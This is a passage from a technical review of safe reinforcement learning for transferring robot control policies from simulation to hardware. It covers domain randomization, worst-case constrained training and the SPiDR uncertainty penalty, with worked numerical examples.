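The theory also tightens Chen and colleagues' bound on lost return, which loosens as training draws environments close to the real one less often. Fickinger and colleagues show that the fitted distribution eventually puts more than half of its probability within any chosen distance of the true values, so this effect at most doubles the bound's main term.

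Two of the proof's assumptions matter a great deal for safety. The first is that the log contains motions that reveal the parameters. If the wheeled robot's log comes from a careful controller that never braked harder than 2 m/s², any friction coefficient above about 0.2 explains it perfectly. Fickinger and colleagues prove that in such cases the fit approaches the set of distributions that explain the data equally well, so it could settle on 0.25, which allows a speed of 2.2 m/s, or on 0.8, which allows 4.0 m/s. A safe controller avoids the situations that would show where the limit is, so its logs tend to be least informative about the parameters that matter most for safety.

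The other assumption is that some setting of the simulator reproduces the real robot. If none does, the fit still converges to the distribution that best matches the log. For the joint with the unmodeled spring, a long log at a single speed would give a narrow distribution around the wrong inertia, and more data would narrow the range further without correcting it. Fitting logs from different speeds separately would reveal the error here too.

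### Changing the distribution during training

Other methods adjust the distribution while the policy trains. Fickinger and colleagues cite work by Rajeswaran and colleagues (2016) and Muratore and colleagues (2020) that refines the simulator's parameters with trial runs on the target system. They object that this requires repeated and possibly unsafe runs on hardware, since the policy is still unfinished. Kaushik and colleagues found a way to limit the danger in 2022. According to As and colleagues, the method trains a collection of policies in simulation, then uses safe Bayesian optimization, a cautious search procedure, to pick one that is both safe and good on the real robot. It selects among finished policies and does not change the ranges, but it is one of the few approaches here whose selection rule includes safety.

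Mehta and colleagues' Active Domain Randomization uses no hardware during training. It looks for environments where the policy behaves most differently from how it behaves in a reference environment, and trains on those more often. The engineer sets the outer limits of the ranges, and the method changes only how often it samples values within them.

Those weights affect safety under an averaged constraint. In the example with ten floors, running at full speed everywhere had an average cost of 24, just within the budget of 25. If training drew the slippery floor one time in five instead of one in ten, that average would rise to 38 and exceed the budget. A policy that used the careful gait on the slippery floor would still be within budget. An adaptive method that sought out high-cost environments could correct some of the violations that averaging hides, while one that favored environments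 where the policy earns high return would make the problem worse. A method guided by return, or by differences in behavior, could have either effect.

### Widening the range in steps

A curriculum starts with a narrow range and widens it as the policy improves, mainly because a policy that starts out on stairs, ice and heavy loads may never learn to stand. Lee suggests keeping some easier cases in the mix so that the policy doesn't forget them, and checking that the final distribution still covers the intended conditions. This check matters for safety because a curriculum that advances with the success rate can stall just short of the conditions where the robot will be in danger.

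Danesh and colleagues use a curriculum to decide where to stop. Their method needs a small log from the real robot, recorded with a default controller that engineers already trust, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Train a policy together with several critics, networks that each estimate the return to expect from a given state and action. On data from the current range, the critics learn to be accurate. On data from a slightly wider range, an extra training term pushes their estimates away from the correct values, so that they disagree there.
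2. Run the critics on the real robot's log and measure how much they disagree.
3. If the disagreement is above a threshold, taken from how much the critics disagree in familiar environments, widen the range and continue training. If it is below, deploy the policy.

The ANYmal log consisted of ten runs. Danesh and colleagues started with an added body mass between −1 and 1 kg. The policy walked stably in simulation, but the critics' estimates differed too much on the real log. After the range grew to ±3 kg and the policy trained a little longer, the difference fell below the threshold, so the team stopped widening the range. The simulator's default was ±5 kg, and they argue that stopping early avoids needless caution. They set the friction range in the same way. The robot then walked for 60 seconds at a time on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo, and also with a 3 kg payload. It completed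 every trial without a fall, a motor over-current or overheating.

That is a good result on hardware, and the procedure doesn't require running an unproven policy on the robot before the deployment decision. But the test behind that decision measures familiarity rather than safety. The critics estimate return, so their disagreement can be low even when a policy earns a high return by running a joint past its limit. In simulation, Danesh and colleagues also checked the threshold against return. On a four-legged robot whose mass grew to as much as ten times its default, lower disagreement went with higher return in the target environment, but they didn't compare a safety cost with a budget. The 3 kg payload also lies exactly at the edge of the final range, so the trials tested nothing harsher than the training conditions.

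Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that the log also has to resemble deployment. If it held only ten runs on a dry floor, a policy that had never trained on a wet floor could pass. Their method randomizes one parameter at a time, so it doesn't yet search for bad combinations.

In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) train policies for the worst case among all next-state distributions within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\epsilon$ from the nominal simulator's prediction. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Choosing $\epsilon$ involves the same trade-off as choosing the width of a parameter range. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a small $\epsilon$ left policies fragile and a large one made them overly conservative.

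Their remedy is to raise $\epsilon$ gradually toward a target $\epsilon_{\text{max}}$ with the update

$$\epsilon \leftarrow \epsilon - \eta\Big(\tfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\beta + 2\alpha\,(\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{max}})\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\alpha$ sets the pull toward the target. The quantity $\bar\beta$ measures how much expected return the policy would lose if $\epsilon$ grew slightly. When extra robustness is expensive, the curriculum slows down or retreats until the policy has caught up. Policies trained this way earned 24.1 percent more return on average under various disturbances than the alternatives, which included fixed and hand-scheduled values of $\epsilon$.

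For safety, the update has an awkward property. It comes to rest where the two terms in the bracket cancel, which is at

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{max}} - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\bar\beta}{2\alpha}.$$

As long as robustness still reduces return, this point lies below the target. The gap is widest for tasks where robustness reduces return the most, and in those tasks a limit is often hardest to stay within. An engineer who needs protection up to $\epsilon_{\text{max}}$ should therefore check the final value instead of assuming that the curriculum reached the target, or raise $\alpha$ until it does.

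### Environments that no policy can handle

Wide ranges sometimes contain environments where the task is impossible. If the wheeled robot is moving at 1.5 m/s when an obstacle appears 1 m ahead, every policy crashes at friction coefficients below 0.115 because the robot cannot stop in time.

Environments in which no policy can be safe can distort what the policy learns everywhere else. Suppose the policy may crash in at most 10 percent of runs on average, and 5 percent of the simulated floors are so slippery that any policy would crash. The unavoidable crashes use up half of the limit. On the other floors, the policy can then crash in only about 5 percent of runs instead of 10, so it has to slow down where driving faster would have been acceptable. If the constraint must hold in each environment separately, no policy can satisfy it. The Lagrange multiplier then keeps rising, and the policy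 gives up more and more return without ever meeting the constraint.

Lanier and colleagues show that impossible environments can also make a policy reckless. In their Lava World, an agent on a small platform searches for a goal that it can't see. It loses 1 point per step, for up to 20 steps, until it finds the goal. Stepping into the surrounding lava ends the episode with a penalty of 15, even if the goal is there. The goal's position is random, and most of the possible positions are in the lava. An agent trained with uniform domain randomization learns to step straight into the lava.

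Suppose the agent loses 10 points by searching when the goal is on the platform and the full 20 when it isn't. Searching is then better than jumping only if fewer than half of the goals are in the lava. When most are in the lava, jumping immediately gives the best average, so the agent jumps even when the goal is a few steps away on solid ground.

In another of their examples, training on the hardest case makes a robot too cautious. The robot has to decide whether to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets, one of which is locked, and it is penalized for a failed attempt. If training always puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, the robot learns never to try, even though in deployment the bowl is always in a cabinet that opens.

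Their remedy is to train only on environments that some policy can solve. They call an environment feasible if the best policy for it would earn at least a chosen return $R$:

$$\max_\pi J_\xi(\pi) \ge R.$$

The set of feasible environments isn't known in advance, so the program estimates it by training a separate policy on each candidate environment alone and checking whether the return reaches $R$. An opponent then picks the hardest environments it can find for the main policy, with a heavy penalty for picking an infeasible one.

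Lanier and colleagues tested this on Lava World and on three simulated robots pushed by random horizontal forces. They scored each policy by its worst return over the feasible environments, and their method did best. Ordinary domain randomization did well in some settings, such as the one-legged hopping robot with the highest of three values of $R$, but poorly in others. To determine which environments were feasible, they tried 121 settings of the forces and trained seven policies for each, or 847 training runs per robot. They did this only to check the results, but it gives an idea of how much computation is needed even with just two randomized parameters.

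The test uses return. A safety version would have to require that a single policy achieve both $C_\xi(\pi) \le d$ and $J_\xi(\pi) \ge R$. If it required only that some policy keep its cost within the budget, almost every environment would count as feasible, because a robot that stands still rarely exceeds a limit. The choice of $R$ is a safety decision, since a higher value removes more of the difficult environments from training.

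The estimate can also be dangerously wrong, because reinforcement learning sometimes fails on tasks that are hard but feasible. The program would then label the environment infeasible and drop it, and the main policy would never practice on a floor that the deployed robot might have handled.

Correctly labeling a condition as impossible to handle safely affects only training. If a wet ramp is too steep for any policy to stop on, leaving it out of the simulator lets the robot drive sensibly elsewhere, but the engineers still have to keep the robot off the ramp.

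## What changes when the constraint must hold in the worst simulated cases?

Once engineers have chosen the randomization ranges, they can require the policy to stay within its budget in every environment those ranges allow, rather than on average. Good results on easy floors then can't offset a violation on a dangerous one. But a single implausible environment can determine how the robot behaves everywhere, and the worst environment is hard to find when many parameters vary.

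### The robust constrained problem

The formal version starts with an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$, which contains every version of the dynamics that the real robot might have. It could hold one entry for each simulator setting in the randomization ranges, or everything within some distance of the nominal simulator's predictions. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, state the problem as

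$$\max_\pi\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P} J_p(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p'\in\mathcal P} C_{p'}(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J_p$ and $C_p$ are the expected return and cost under dynamics $p$. The constraint says that the worst-case cost must stay within the budget, which is the per-environment constraint in another form. The objective also raises the lowest return, but this part is optional. Mankowitz and colleagues have a second version that maximizes return in the nominal environment and applies the worst case only to the cost.

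The training distribution $\mu$ no longer appears, so how often training draws an environment doesn't matter. In the ten-floor example, the constraint therefore rules out running at full speed everywhere, however rare the slippery floor is.

### Between the average and the worst case

A compromise is to limit the CVaR over environments, which is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of them. At full speed, the cost is 10 on nine floors and 150 on one. The table applies the budget of 25 to the mean, the average over the worst two floors, and the maximum.

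| Quantity that must not exceed 25 | Value at full speed | Highest cost allowed on the slippery floor if the others cost 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten floors | 24 | 160 |
| Average of the worst two (CVaR, worst fifth) | 80 | 40 |
| Worst floor | 150 | 25 |

The CVaR limit also bounds how many floors can exceed the budget, which the averaged constraint can't do. If two floors each exceeded the budget of 25, the average of the worst two would too, so at most one floor can be over.

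Reweighting the floors also gives 80. Suppose each floor's weight in the average can grow to at most five times its original share. The average is then highest when the slippery floor has a weight of 0.5 and the other floors share the remaining 0.5, which gives 75 + 5 = 80. With a cap of ten times, the slippery floor takes all the weight and the result is the maximum.

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, shift weight toward the simulated environments in which the policy earns least. They use a softer cap, which limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weights and the old ones. They consider a hard minimum too extreme. It would put all the weight on one of $m$ equally likely samples, which gives a divergence of $\log m$, or 2.3 for ten samples, so any limit below that rules it out. Their method reweights environments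 by return and has no safety constraint.

CVaR can also be computed over episodes, as Tetteh and Fleming did. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) instead limits the CVaR of quantities such as a robot's velocity as it moves through one environment. A policy can satisfy either constraint in the nominal environment and still be dangerous on a type of floor it hasn't encountered.

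Costs in a very small worst fraction of environments are hard to estimate. With 100 sampled environments, the worst 1 percent is a single environment, so the estimate can change sharply with every new sample. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that CVaR estimates become unstable when the permitted violation level is very low. Its method is named after Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the tail using only the mean and standard deviation. At full speed, the mean cost across the ten floors is 24 and the standard deviation is 42, so at most a tenth of floors can have a cost of 24 + 3 × 42 = 150 or more. The bound is exact here, but it overestimates the tail when costs are less lopsided.

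### Why the worst case is hard to compute

Engineers can find the worst of ten floors by running the policy on each, but they can't try every combination of dozens of continuous parameters. They would also have to repeat the search each time the policy changed.

Reinforcement learning usually avoids evaluating whole episodes by working one step at a time. The expected future cost from a state equals the cost of the current step plus the discounted future cost from the next state. A critic network learns to satisfy this relation, called the Bellman equation. The robust version inserts a maximum:

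$$V_c(s) = c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}} \mathbb E_{s'\sim p}\big[V_c(s')\big],\qquad a=\pi(s).$$

$V_c(s)$ is the worst-case future cost from state $s$, and $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ is the set of possible next-state distributions after action $a$ in that state. The equation gives the exact worst case if the worst dynamics can be chosen independently for each state and action. This property is called rectangularity because the uncertainty set is then a Cartesian product, $\mathcal P=\times_{s,a}\mathcal P_{s,a}$, just as a rectangle is the product of two intervals. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explain how rectangularity lets the classical step-by-step algorithms find optimal policies efficiently. Without any assumption about the set, even computing or approximating one policy's worst-case total is NP-hard, according to *Revisiting Subgradient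 Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026).

Randomized simulators usually aren't rectangular because a parameter such as the robot's payload stays fixed for a whole episode and affects every state. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives such shared parameters as a common reason why realistic uncertainty sets aren't rectangular.

Suppose a robot climbs onto a platform and then steps down, carrying a load of unknown mass. Climbing uses 20 units of the safety budget with a heavy load, which strains the motors, and 5 with a light one. Stepping down uses 5 with a heavy load and 20 with a light one, which makes the robot bounce. The total is 25 for either load, exactly the budget. The robust Bellman equation instead combines a heavy load on the way up with a light load on the way down, which gives a total of 40. Training therefore rejects a policy that is safe with either load.

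The same thing happens between actions. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad one otherwise, while a second action has the two probabilities swapped. Whatever $p$ is, an agent that picks an action by tossing a coin reaches the good state half the time. But if the worst case is computed with a separate $p$ for each action, both actions lead to the bad state for certain, and no policy is better than any other.

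These errors are at least on the safe side. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) explains that the rectangular version of a coupled set contains the original set, so a guarantee for the rectangular version also covers the original. Weaker forms of the assumption reduce the pessimism. One of them, s-rectangularity, picks the dynamics separately for each state but jointly for all the actions there. It restores the coin toss to its correct value of one half, but it doesn't help with the platform, because climbing and stepping down happen in different states.

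Rectangularity is more realistic when conditions change during an episode. A warehouse floor may be dry in one aisle and wet in the next, and training that draws one friction value per episode never includes such changes. The robust equation accounts for them, but it also assumes that every aisle is as slippery as the range allows.

*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) keeps the parameter fixed for the whole episode, as with mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly from one another but don't change while they work. The critic takes the simulator's parameters as an extra input, so the algorithm can search for the setting with the lowest predicted return while it improves the policy. The search can stop at a setting that is only locally the worst, so the algorithm tracks several candidates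 and replaces those that come too close together or are rarely the worst. Fixing the parameter avoids the pessimism of rectangularity, but the search isn't guaranteed to find the true worst case. The method covers only return, not safety constraints.

### The robust Bellman update

Mankowitz and colleagues applied the robust constraint to simulated robots in 2020. Their policy always acts in the nominal environment. At each step, the program also computes the next state the same action would have produced in three altered simulators, for example ones with different pole lengths, and stores all the next states together.

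The return critic then learns from the next state with the lowest predicted future return, and the cost critic from the one with the highest predicted future cost. If the current step costs 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the next states have predicted future costs of 8, 10, 12 and 20, the cost critic's target is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. Averaging the four predicted costs would give a target of 12.25. The Lagrange multiplier also responds to this worst-case cost estimate instead of the measured cost.

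The experiments covered six tasks with a cart and pole, a two-legged walker and a quadruped. Each policy ran under nine or ten versions of the dynamics that weren't used in training, though they differed in the same parameter that training varied. The overshoot is the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit, or zero if the policy is within the limit. The table gives results for two underlying learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO.

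| Worst case applied to | Return, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Return only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Making only the return robust raised the return under altered dynamics but left the overshoot almost unchanged. A policy can therefore learn to perform well across different dynamics without learning to be safe across them. The differences in return are less certain than those in overshoot because the returns have spreads of 57 to 93 points.

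Applying the worst case to the cost nearly halved the overshoot but did not eliminate it. Mankowitz and colleagues list limits of 0.1 and 0.115 for individual tasks, so an average overshoot of 0.10 is about as large as the limit. Three altered simulators per task are a small sample of the possible dynamics, and the worst case may lie between or beyond them.

On one task the method erred toward caution instead. Mankowitz and colleagues trained the walker with altered thigh lengths, and both versions with a robust constraint ended far below the cost limit in the nominal environment and in an unseen one. They concede that such policies may be overly conservative. The Lagrange multiplier stayed above zero even though the measured cost was well within the limit. They attribute this to the data, which include full episodes from the nominal environment but only single next states from the altered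 ones. The algorithm must estimate the worst case from those single steps, as in the platform example, and that estimate can be higher than the cost of any complete episode.

### Reweighted Bellman targets

Queeney and Benosman's method of 2023, RAMU, replaces the maximum with a weighted average and doesn't need altered simulators. It works as follows:

1. Record a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ in the single training environment.
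2. Invent five alternative next states by stretching or shrinking the change in each coordinate by a random amount of up to 20 percent. If a joint moved 0.10 radians, the alternatives lie between 0.08 and 0.12.
3. Compute the cost critic's target for each alternative and sort the five from highest to lowest.
4. Average them with fixed weights that favor the highest, and train the critic on the result. For return, the weights favor the lowest.

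The weights come from a formula called the Wang transform. At the setting Queeney and Benosman used, they are about 46, 23, 15, 10 and 6 percent. If the alternatives have predicted future costs of 20, 12, 10, 10 and 8, the weighted average is 15, compared with a plain average of 12 and a maximum of 20. Other weights would turn the method into plain averaging or CVaR.

Queeney and Benosman prove that this simple average solves a robust problem, giving the same answer as finding the worst reweighting of the possible dynamics within limits set by the formula. They also reweight separately at each state and action, so the reweighting is rectangular and can produce impossible combinations like the changing payload.

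The method's protection depends on how it generates next states. It multiplies the observed change, so a coordinate that didn't change stays where it was. If a simulated car never slides sideways, none of the five alternatives will either, and no choice of weights will prepare the policy for a skid. Queeney and Benosman say that robustness depends on the user's choice of distribution and risk measure, and that the method limits only expected total cost. In their tests, the weighting kept only slightly more cases within budget than plain averaging did.

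### When return and cost have different worst cases

The environment that minimizes return is often not the one that maximizes cost. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows with a two-state example that Lagrange multiplier methods can fail as a result.

Their example is abstract, but it fits a robot that earns a reward of 1 per step while it works and nothing while it cools its motors. The constraint requires a minimum amount of discounted cooling. At each working step, the robot can keep working or try to cool. An attempt to cool fails with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and after one step of cooling the robot goes back to work. The worst case for cooling is 0.75, because most attempts fail. The worst case for reward is 0.25, because most attempts succeed and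 interrupt the work. The same robot can't have both failure probabilities, but the robust problem requires planning for both.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and the required cooling is 0.1. Under the best policy that depends only on the current state, the robot tries to cool 42 percent of the time and the worst-case return is 1.73. No value of the multiplier produces this policy, because the penalized return is always highest when the robot either never tries to cool, which breaks the constraint, or always tries, which lowers the return to 1.45. Training can swing between these two policies without settling on the right mixture.

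The gap between the original problem and its Lagrangian version can be small and still prove this. Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22, but they calculated it for a required cooling of 1. No policy can meet that requirement, since a robot that always tries is guaranteed only 0.22. With a requirement of 0.1, the gap is about 0.03.

A robot can close this gap by choosing at random, at the start of each episode, whether to always or never try to cool its motors. Trying in 45 percent of episodes meets the requirement in expectation and earns 1.75. But the motors never cool in the other 55 percent, which may be unacceptable if a single hot run can damage them.

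Ma and colleagues drop the multiplier. At each update, their algorithm estimates the worst-case return and worst-case cost. If the cost exceeds its limit, the update aims only to lower the cost. If the cost is within the limit but the return has fallen below the best a safe policy has reached so far, the update aims only to raise the return. The algorithm keeps the best safe policy it has found. On a small grid with a short route past hazards and a longer one around them, it learned the longer route. The non-robust version learned the short one, which breaks the limit when the ground is slippery. A correction to the paper added an error term to the convergence theorem's guarantees on return and safety. This error grows with the size of the uncertainty set, so the guarantees are weaker when engineers are less sure of the dynamics.

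*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) also avoids multipliers. It sets a target for the objective, treats meeting that target as another constraint, and searches for the most demanding target that some safe policy can meet.

Even with a rectangular set and a good algorithm, a policy may need to remember how much of its budget it has left. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) prove this with a three-step problem in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*. In the second step, the agent randomly receives either one unit of reward or one unit of safety credit. In the third step, it chooses which of the two to collect. It needs one unit of safety credit in total. An agent that remembers the second step collects whichever it lacks and always ends with one of each.

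An agent without that memory has to choose at random. If the two chance outcomes are equally likely, it can collect safety credit half the time and still average one unit each of reward and safety credit. If the probability could be off by 0.1 in either direction, it must collect safety credit 60 percent of the time to be sure of meeting the requirement, and its worst-case reward falls to 0.8. Ganguly and Ghosh therefore add the remaining budget to the state. The bound on the number of simulated steps their algorithm needs grows with the fifth power of the episode length. For a 100-step episode that factor alone is ten billion, so the bound is little help in estimating training time for a real robot.

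### A separate limit for every sampled model

Engineers can avoid rectangularity by sampling a set of complete dynamics models, keeping each one fixed for the whole episode, and giving each its own constraint. On the platform, they would check the heavy and light loads separately and find a cost of 25 for each.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) applies a worst-case constraint to a robot that learns on hardware and must stay safe during training as well as afterward. The algorithm learns several models of the dynamics from data. It maximizes return under the average model while requiring the cost to stay below a slightly reduced budget in every sampled model.

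Vignola and colleagues prove that the real cost then stays within the budget with high probability if the real dynamics belong to the class of models and at least one safe policy is known at the start. The proof requires enough samples for one to match the real robot closely, and the budget reduction covers the remaining difference. That reduction grows with the square of the episode length. For a 100-step episode with four state variables, a noise level of 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, a reduction of 1 requires a sample that predicts every next state to within five millionths. They acknowledge that the required number of samples can be large, but find that far fewer are enough in practice.

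In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tests, the method stayed within its limit throughout training, while a version that applied the constraint only to the average model broke the limit on both tasks. On a real remote-controlled race car, the method started from recorded data, improved on the initial policy and stayed safe. Constraining only the average estimate led to more kinetic energy lost in collisions with an obstacle during training. This is evidence from hardware that averaged and separate constraints differ, but it comes from three training runs on one car. The car also used an ensemble of neural networks, which the safety theorem doesn't cover.

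This method needs a policy evaluation for every sampled model at each update. In SPiDR, As and colleagues avoid that work by adding a penalty to the cost and using a single constraint. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, also object to the pure worst case, which they describe as overly conservative and too demanding to compute. They sort possible disturbances into levels by size, and a small network learns how much weight to give each combination of levels. The weights need not be additive, so two disturbances together can count for more than the sum of their separate effects, as may well be the case for a heavy payload on a wet ramp.

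### A task where pessimism did worst

Assuming unfavorable dynamics can also make a robot worse at its task. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (Esteban, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of combining results from randomized simulations. In the simulated task, a small round pusher had to move a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. A planner controlled the pusher, with no trained policy. It repeatedly drew 128 candidate action sequences, simulated each one half a second ahead, and carried out the start of the best one.

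The planner tested each candidate in up to 64 simulations with different friction, contact properties, masses and motor gains. It scored the candidate by its average cost, its highest cost (pessimistic) or its lowest cost (optimistic). Over 20 trials per setting, the pessimistic score generally did worst and got worse as the number of simulations grew. The optimistic score was best or close to it, and the average was in between. With the pessimistic score, the block often stalled before reaching the target.

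Esteban and colleagues suspect that pessimism keeps the search from finding useful actions. Few random candidates touch the block in a helpful way, and a push that works under one friction value may miss under another. In their illustration, candidate A has costs of 1, 8 and 9 in three simulations, and candidate B has a cost of 4 in all of them. Pessimistic scoring ranks B first because its highest cost is 4, compared with 9 for A. Optimistic scoring ranks A first because its lowest cost is 1, compared with 4 for B. B is reliable but makes little progress, while A has a chance of moving the block, and if it fails, the planner can try again a moment later. Adding simulations makes it more likely that a promising push fails in at least one of them, which would explain why pessimism got worse with more randomization.

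The costs in this study measure task performance, mainly the block's distance from its target and its angle, with small terms for the pusher's position and speed. The planner had no safety constraint. A missed push leaves the block roughly where it was, so the robot loses only time. If the 9 in candidate A stood for a collision that broke the arm, the robot could not try again, and B would be the right choice.

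This is a reason to be more pessimistic about cost than about return, as in Mankowitz and colleagues' second version and Vignola and colleagues' algorithm. But the evidence on return is mixed. In the 2020 experiments, policies trained for the worst case in both cost and return earned at least as much under altered dynamics as those trained for the worst case in cost alone. Esteban and colleagues call their results extremely preliminary because they cover one simulated task and one planning algorithm. They leave open whether the same effect occurs when a policy is trained in advance.

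## Can a penalty on simulator uncertainty restore safety?

A penalty on simulator uncertainty can restore safety if it is at least as large as the extra safety cost that simulator errors cause on the real robot. Nobody can calculate that extra cost without data from the robot. SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization), which As and colleagues tested on the race car and the Go1, replaces it with how much the predicted next state varies across simulators with different parameters, which can be computed in simulation. SPiDR stayed within its cost budget in all their tests, but its theory explains only part of that success.

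### One addition to the training loop

SPiDR leaves the learning algorithm alone and changes only the cost that it receives. At every time step of every simulated episode, the program does the following:

1. The policy picks an action, and the episode's own simulator computes the next state, the reward and the cost, as in ordinary domain randomization.
2. Another $n$ simulators, each with its own parameters drawn from $\mu$, start from the same state and apply the same action.
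3. The program takes the variance of their $n$ predictions for each coordinate of the state and adds these variances up.
4. It multiplies the sum by a weight $\lambda$, adds the result to the cost, and stores the step.
5. The episode continues from the next state that its own simulator computed. The other predictions are thrown away.

In symbols, the penalized cost is

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\,v(s,a),\qquad v(s,a)=\sum_{j}\mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big),$$

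where $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th coordinate of the next state that simulator $i$ predicts. Any constrained method can then keep the average of $\tilde c$ within the original budget $d$. (The $\lambda$ here is a fixed weight that the engineer picks, not the Lagrange multiplier.)

Suppose four simulators predict a joint angle of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 radians and a joint velocity of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 radians per second. The variances are 0.0005 and 0.05, so $v$ is 0.0505, and with $\lambda = 10$ the penalty for the step is about 0.5. Velocity accounts for 99 percent of the penalty because its predictions differ by larger numbers. Switching from radians to degrees would multiply $v$ by about 3,300, so a value of $\lambda$ can only be interpreted if the units of the state are known.

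### How many simulators

On three walking and running tasks, As and colleagues varied $n$ from 1 to 128. The cost stayed within budget on all three from $n = 8$ upward, and larger values barely changed the return. Up to $n = 32$, training took only slightly longer than with ordinary domain randomization. Training a policy that works from camera images took 33 minutes with SPiDR and 30 without. That policy never received the true state, but the simulator had it and could compute the penalty from it.

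Eight simulators are probably enough because of how the program computes the variance. If it divides by $n$, as the paper's proof does, the result is on average $1 - 1/n$ times the true variance. With $n = 1$ the penalty is zero and SPiDR is ordinary domain randomization. The average penalty is half its intended size with $n = 2$ and 88 percent with $n = 8$. Using more than eight simulators can increase it by at most a seventh, which a slightly larger $\lambda$ would do without the extra simulators.

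### What Theorem 4.2 proves

The paper's safety guarantee, Theorem 4.2, concerns a different penalty. It starts from Lemma 4.1, which limits how far the real cost can exceed the average simulated cost. Suppose each step's cost includes a penalty that is at least as large as that step's contribution to the lemma's mismatch term, whichever simulator in the ranges is compared with reality. Then the average penalized cost is at least the real cost. If a policy keeps the former within $d$, the latter is within $d$ too:

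$$C_{p^*}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[\tilde C_\xi(\pi)\big]\;\le\; d.$$

Although the constraint is still an average over $\mu$, a large enough penalty corrects for the averaging as well as for simulator error. In the ten-floor example, full speed has an average cost of 24 but a cost of 150 on the slippery floor. For the theorem to cover a robot on that floor, the penalty would have to add at least 126 to the average, which would rule out full speed.

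The per-step penalty has to be at least $\gamma L_C D_W$, where $D_W$ is the largest distance between a simulated next-state distribution and the real one, and $L_C$ measures how strongly future cost depends on the state. The paper's formula has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because it adds a term averaged over discounted time to a cost summed over discounted time. The guarantee still holds, since a penalty above the minimum is also sufficient. But at a discount factor of 0.99, the paper's penalty is 100 times larger than the lemma requires. This could easily leave no policy that meets the budget, and the theorem assumes that such a policy exists.

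None of this applies directly to the algorithm that ran on the robots, which uses $\lambda v$ and not $\gamma L_C D_W$.

### From variance to the true gap

A separate result, Theorem C.8, connects the two. It states that with high probability

$$\max_{\xi} D_W(p_\xi,p^*)(s,a)\;\le\; C_1\,v(s,a) + C_2\,\kappa + \sqrt{\tfrac{C_3}{n}} + \tfrac{C_4}{n}.$$

Here $\kappa$ limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the simulators' combined prediction and both the real dynamics and each simulated environment. The theorem therefore assumes that the real robot is close to the simulated ones. Adding more simulators does not shrink the theorem's second term. In the proof, $C_2$ is at least 4/3 of the largest distance between two states.

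The proof also needs the predictions to be spread out by some minimum amount $c_{\min}$ in every situation, because a variance is a squared distance and $D_W$ is not. If the predictions lie about 0.01 from their mean, the gap between simulator and reality could be around 0.02, while the variance is only 0.0001. Multiplying the variance by the constant $C_1 = 2/c_{\min}$, here 200, brings it up to 0.02. As the minimum spread approaches zero, $C_1$ grows without limit.

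Under these assumptions, some finite $\lambda$ makes the penalty large enough everywhere, because $v$ is never below $c_{\min}^2$ and a large enough weight can also cover the leftover terms. But how large $\lambda$ must be depends on $L_C$ and $\kappa$, which are unknown.

The theorem also does not support the choice of $n = 8$ simulators, for which the evidence is experimental. The theorem's constants grow with the number of possible states. Even with only three states, at 95 percent confidence, the $\sqrt{C_3/n}$ term alone is nearly three times the largest distance between any two states. $D_W$ can never exceed that distance, so the bound rules nothing out.

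As and colleagues checked the inequality after training. On all six simulated tasks, the average of $\lambda v$ was larger than the difference between the training and testing costs, though only slightly on the humanoid task.

### The penalty on the three-state example

Every quantity is known in the three-state example, where the simulator underestimates the chance of landing in the costly state by 0.1. The states lie one unit apart, so the variance of the next state is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the simulated chance of the costly state. This variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the unsafe action $a_1$ and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the safe action $a_2$.

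The penalty is therefore slightly *higher* on the safe action. It cannot steer the policy away from the dangerous one, and all it can do is use up budget. A policy that picks $a_1$ with probability $q$ has a penalized cost of

$$4.5 + 0.9\,q + \lambda\,(0.25 - 0.01\,q),$$

which has to stay within 5.4. Training chooses the largest $q$ that fits.

| $\lambda$ | Chance of choosing $a_1$ | Real cost (budget 5.4) |
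|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 6.06 |
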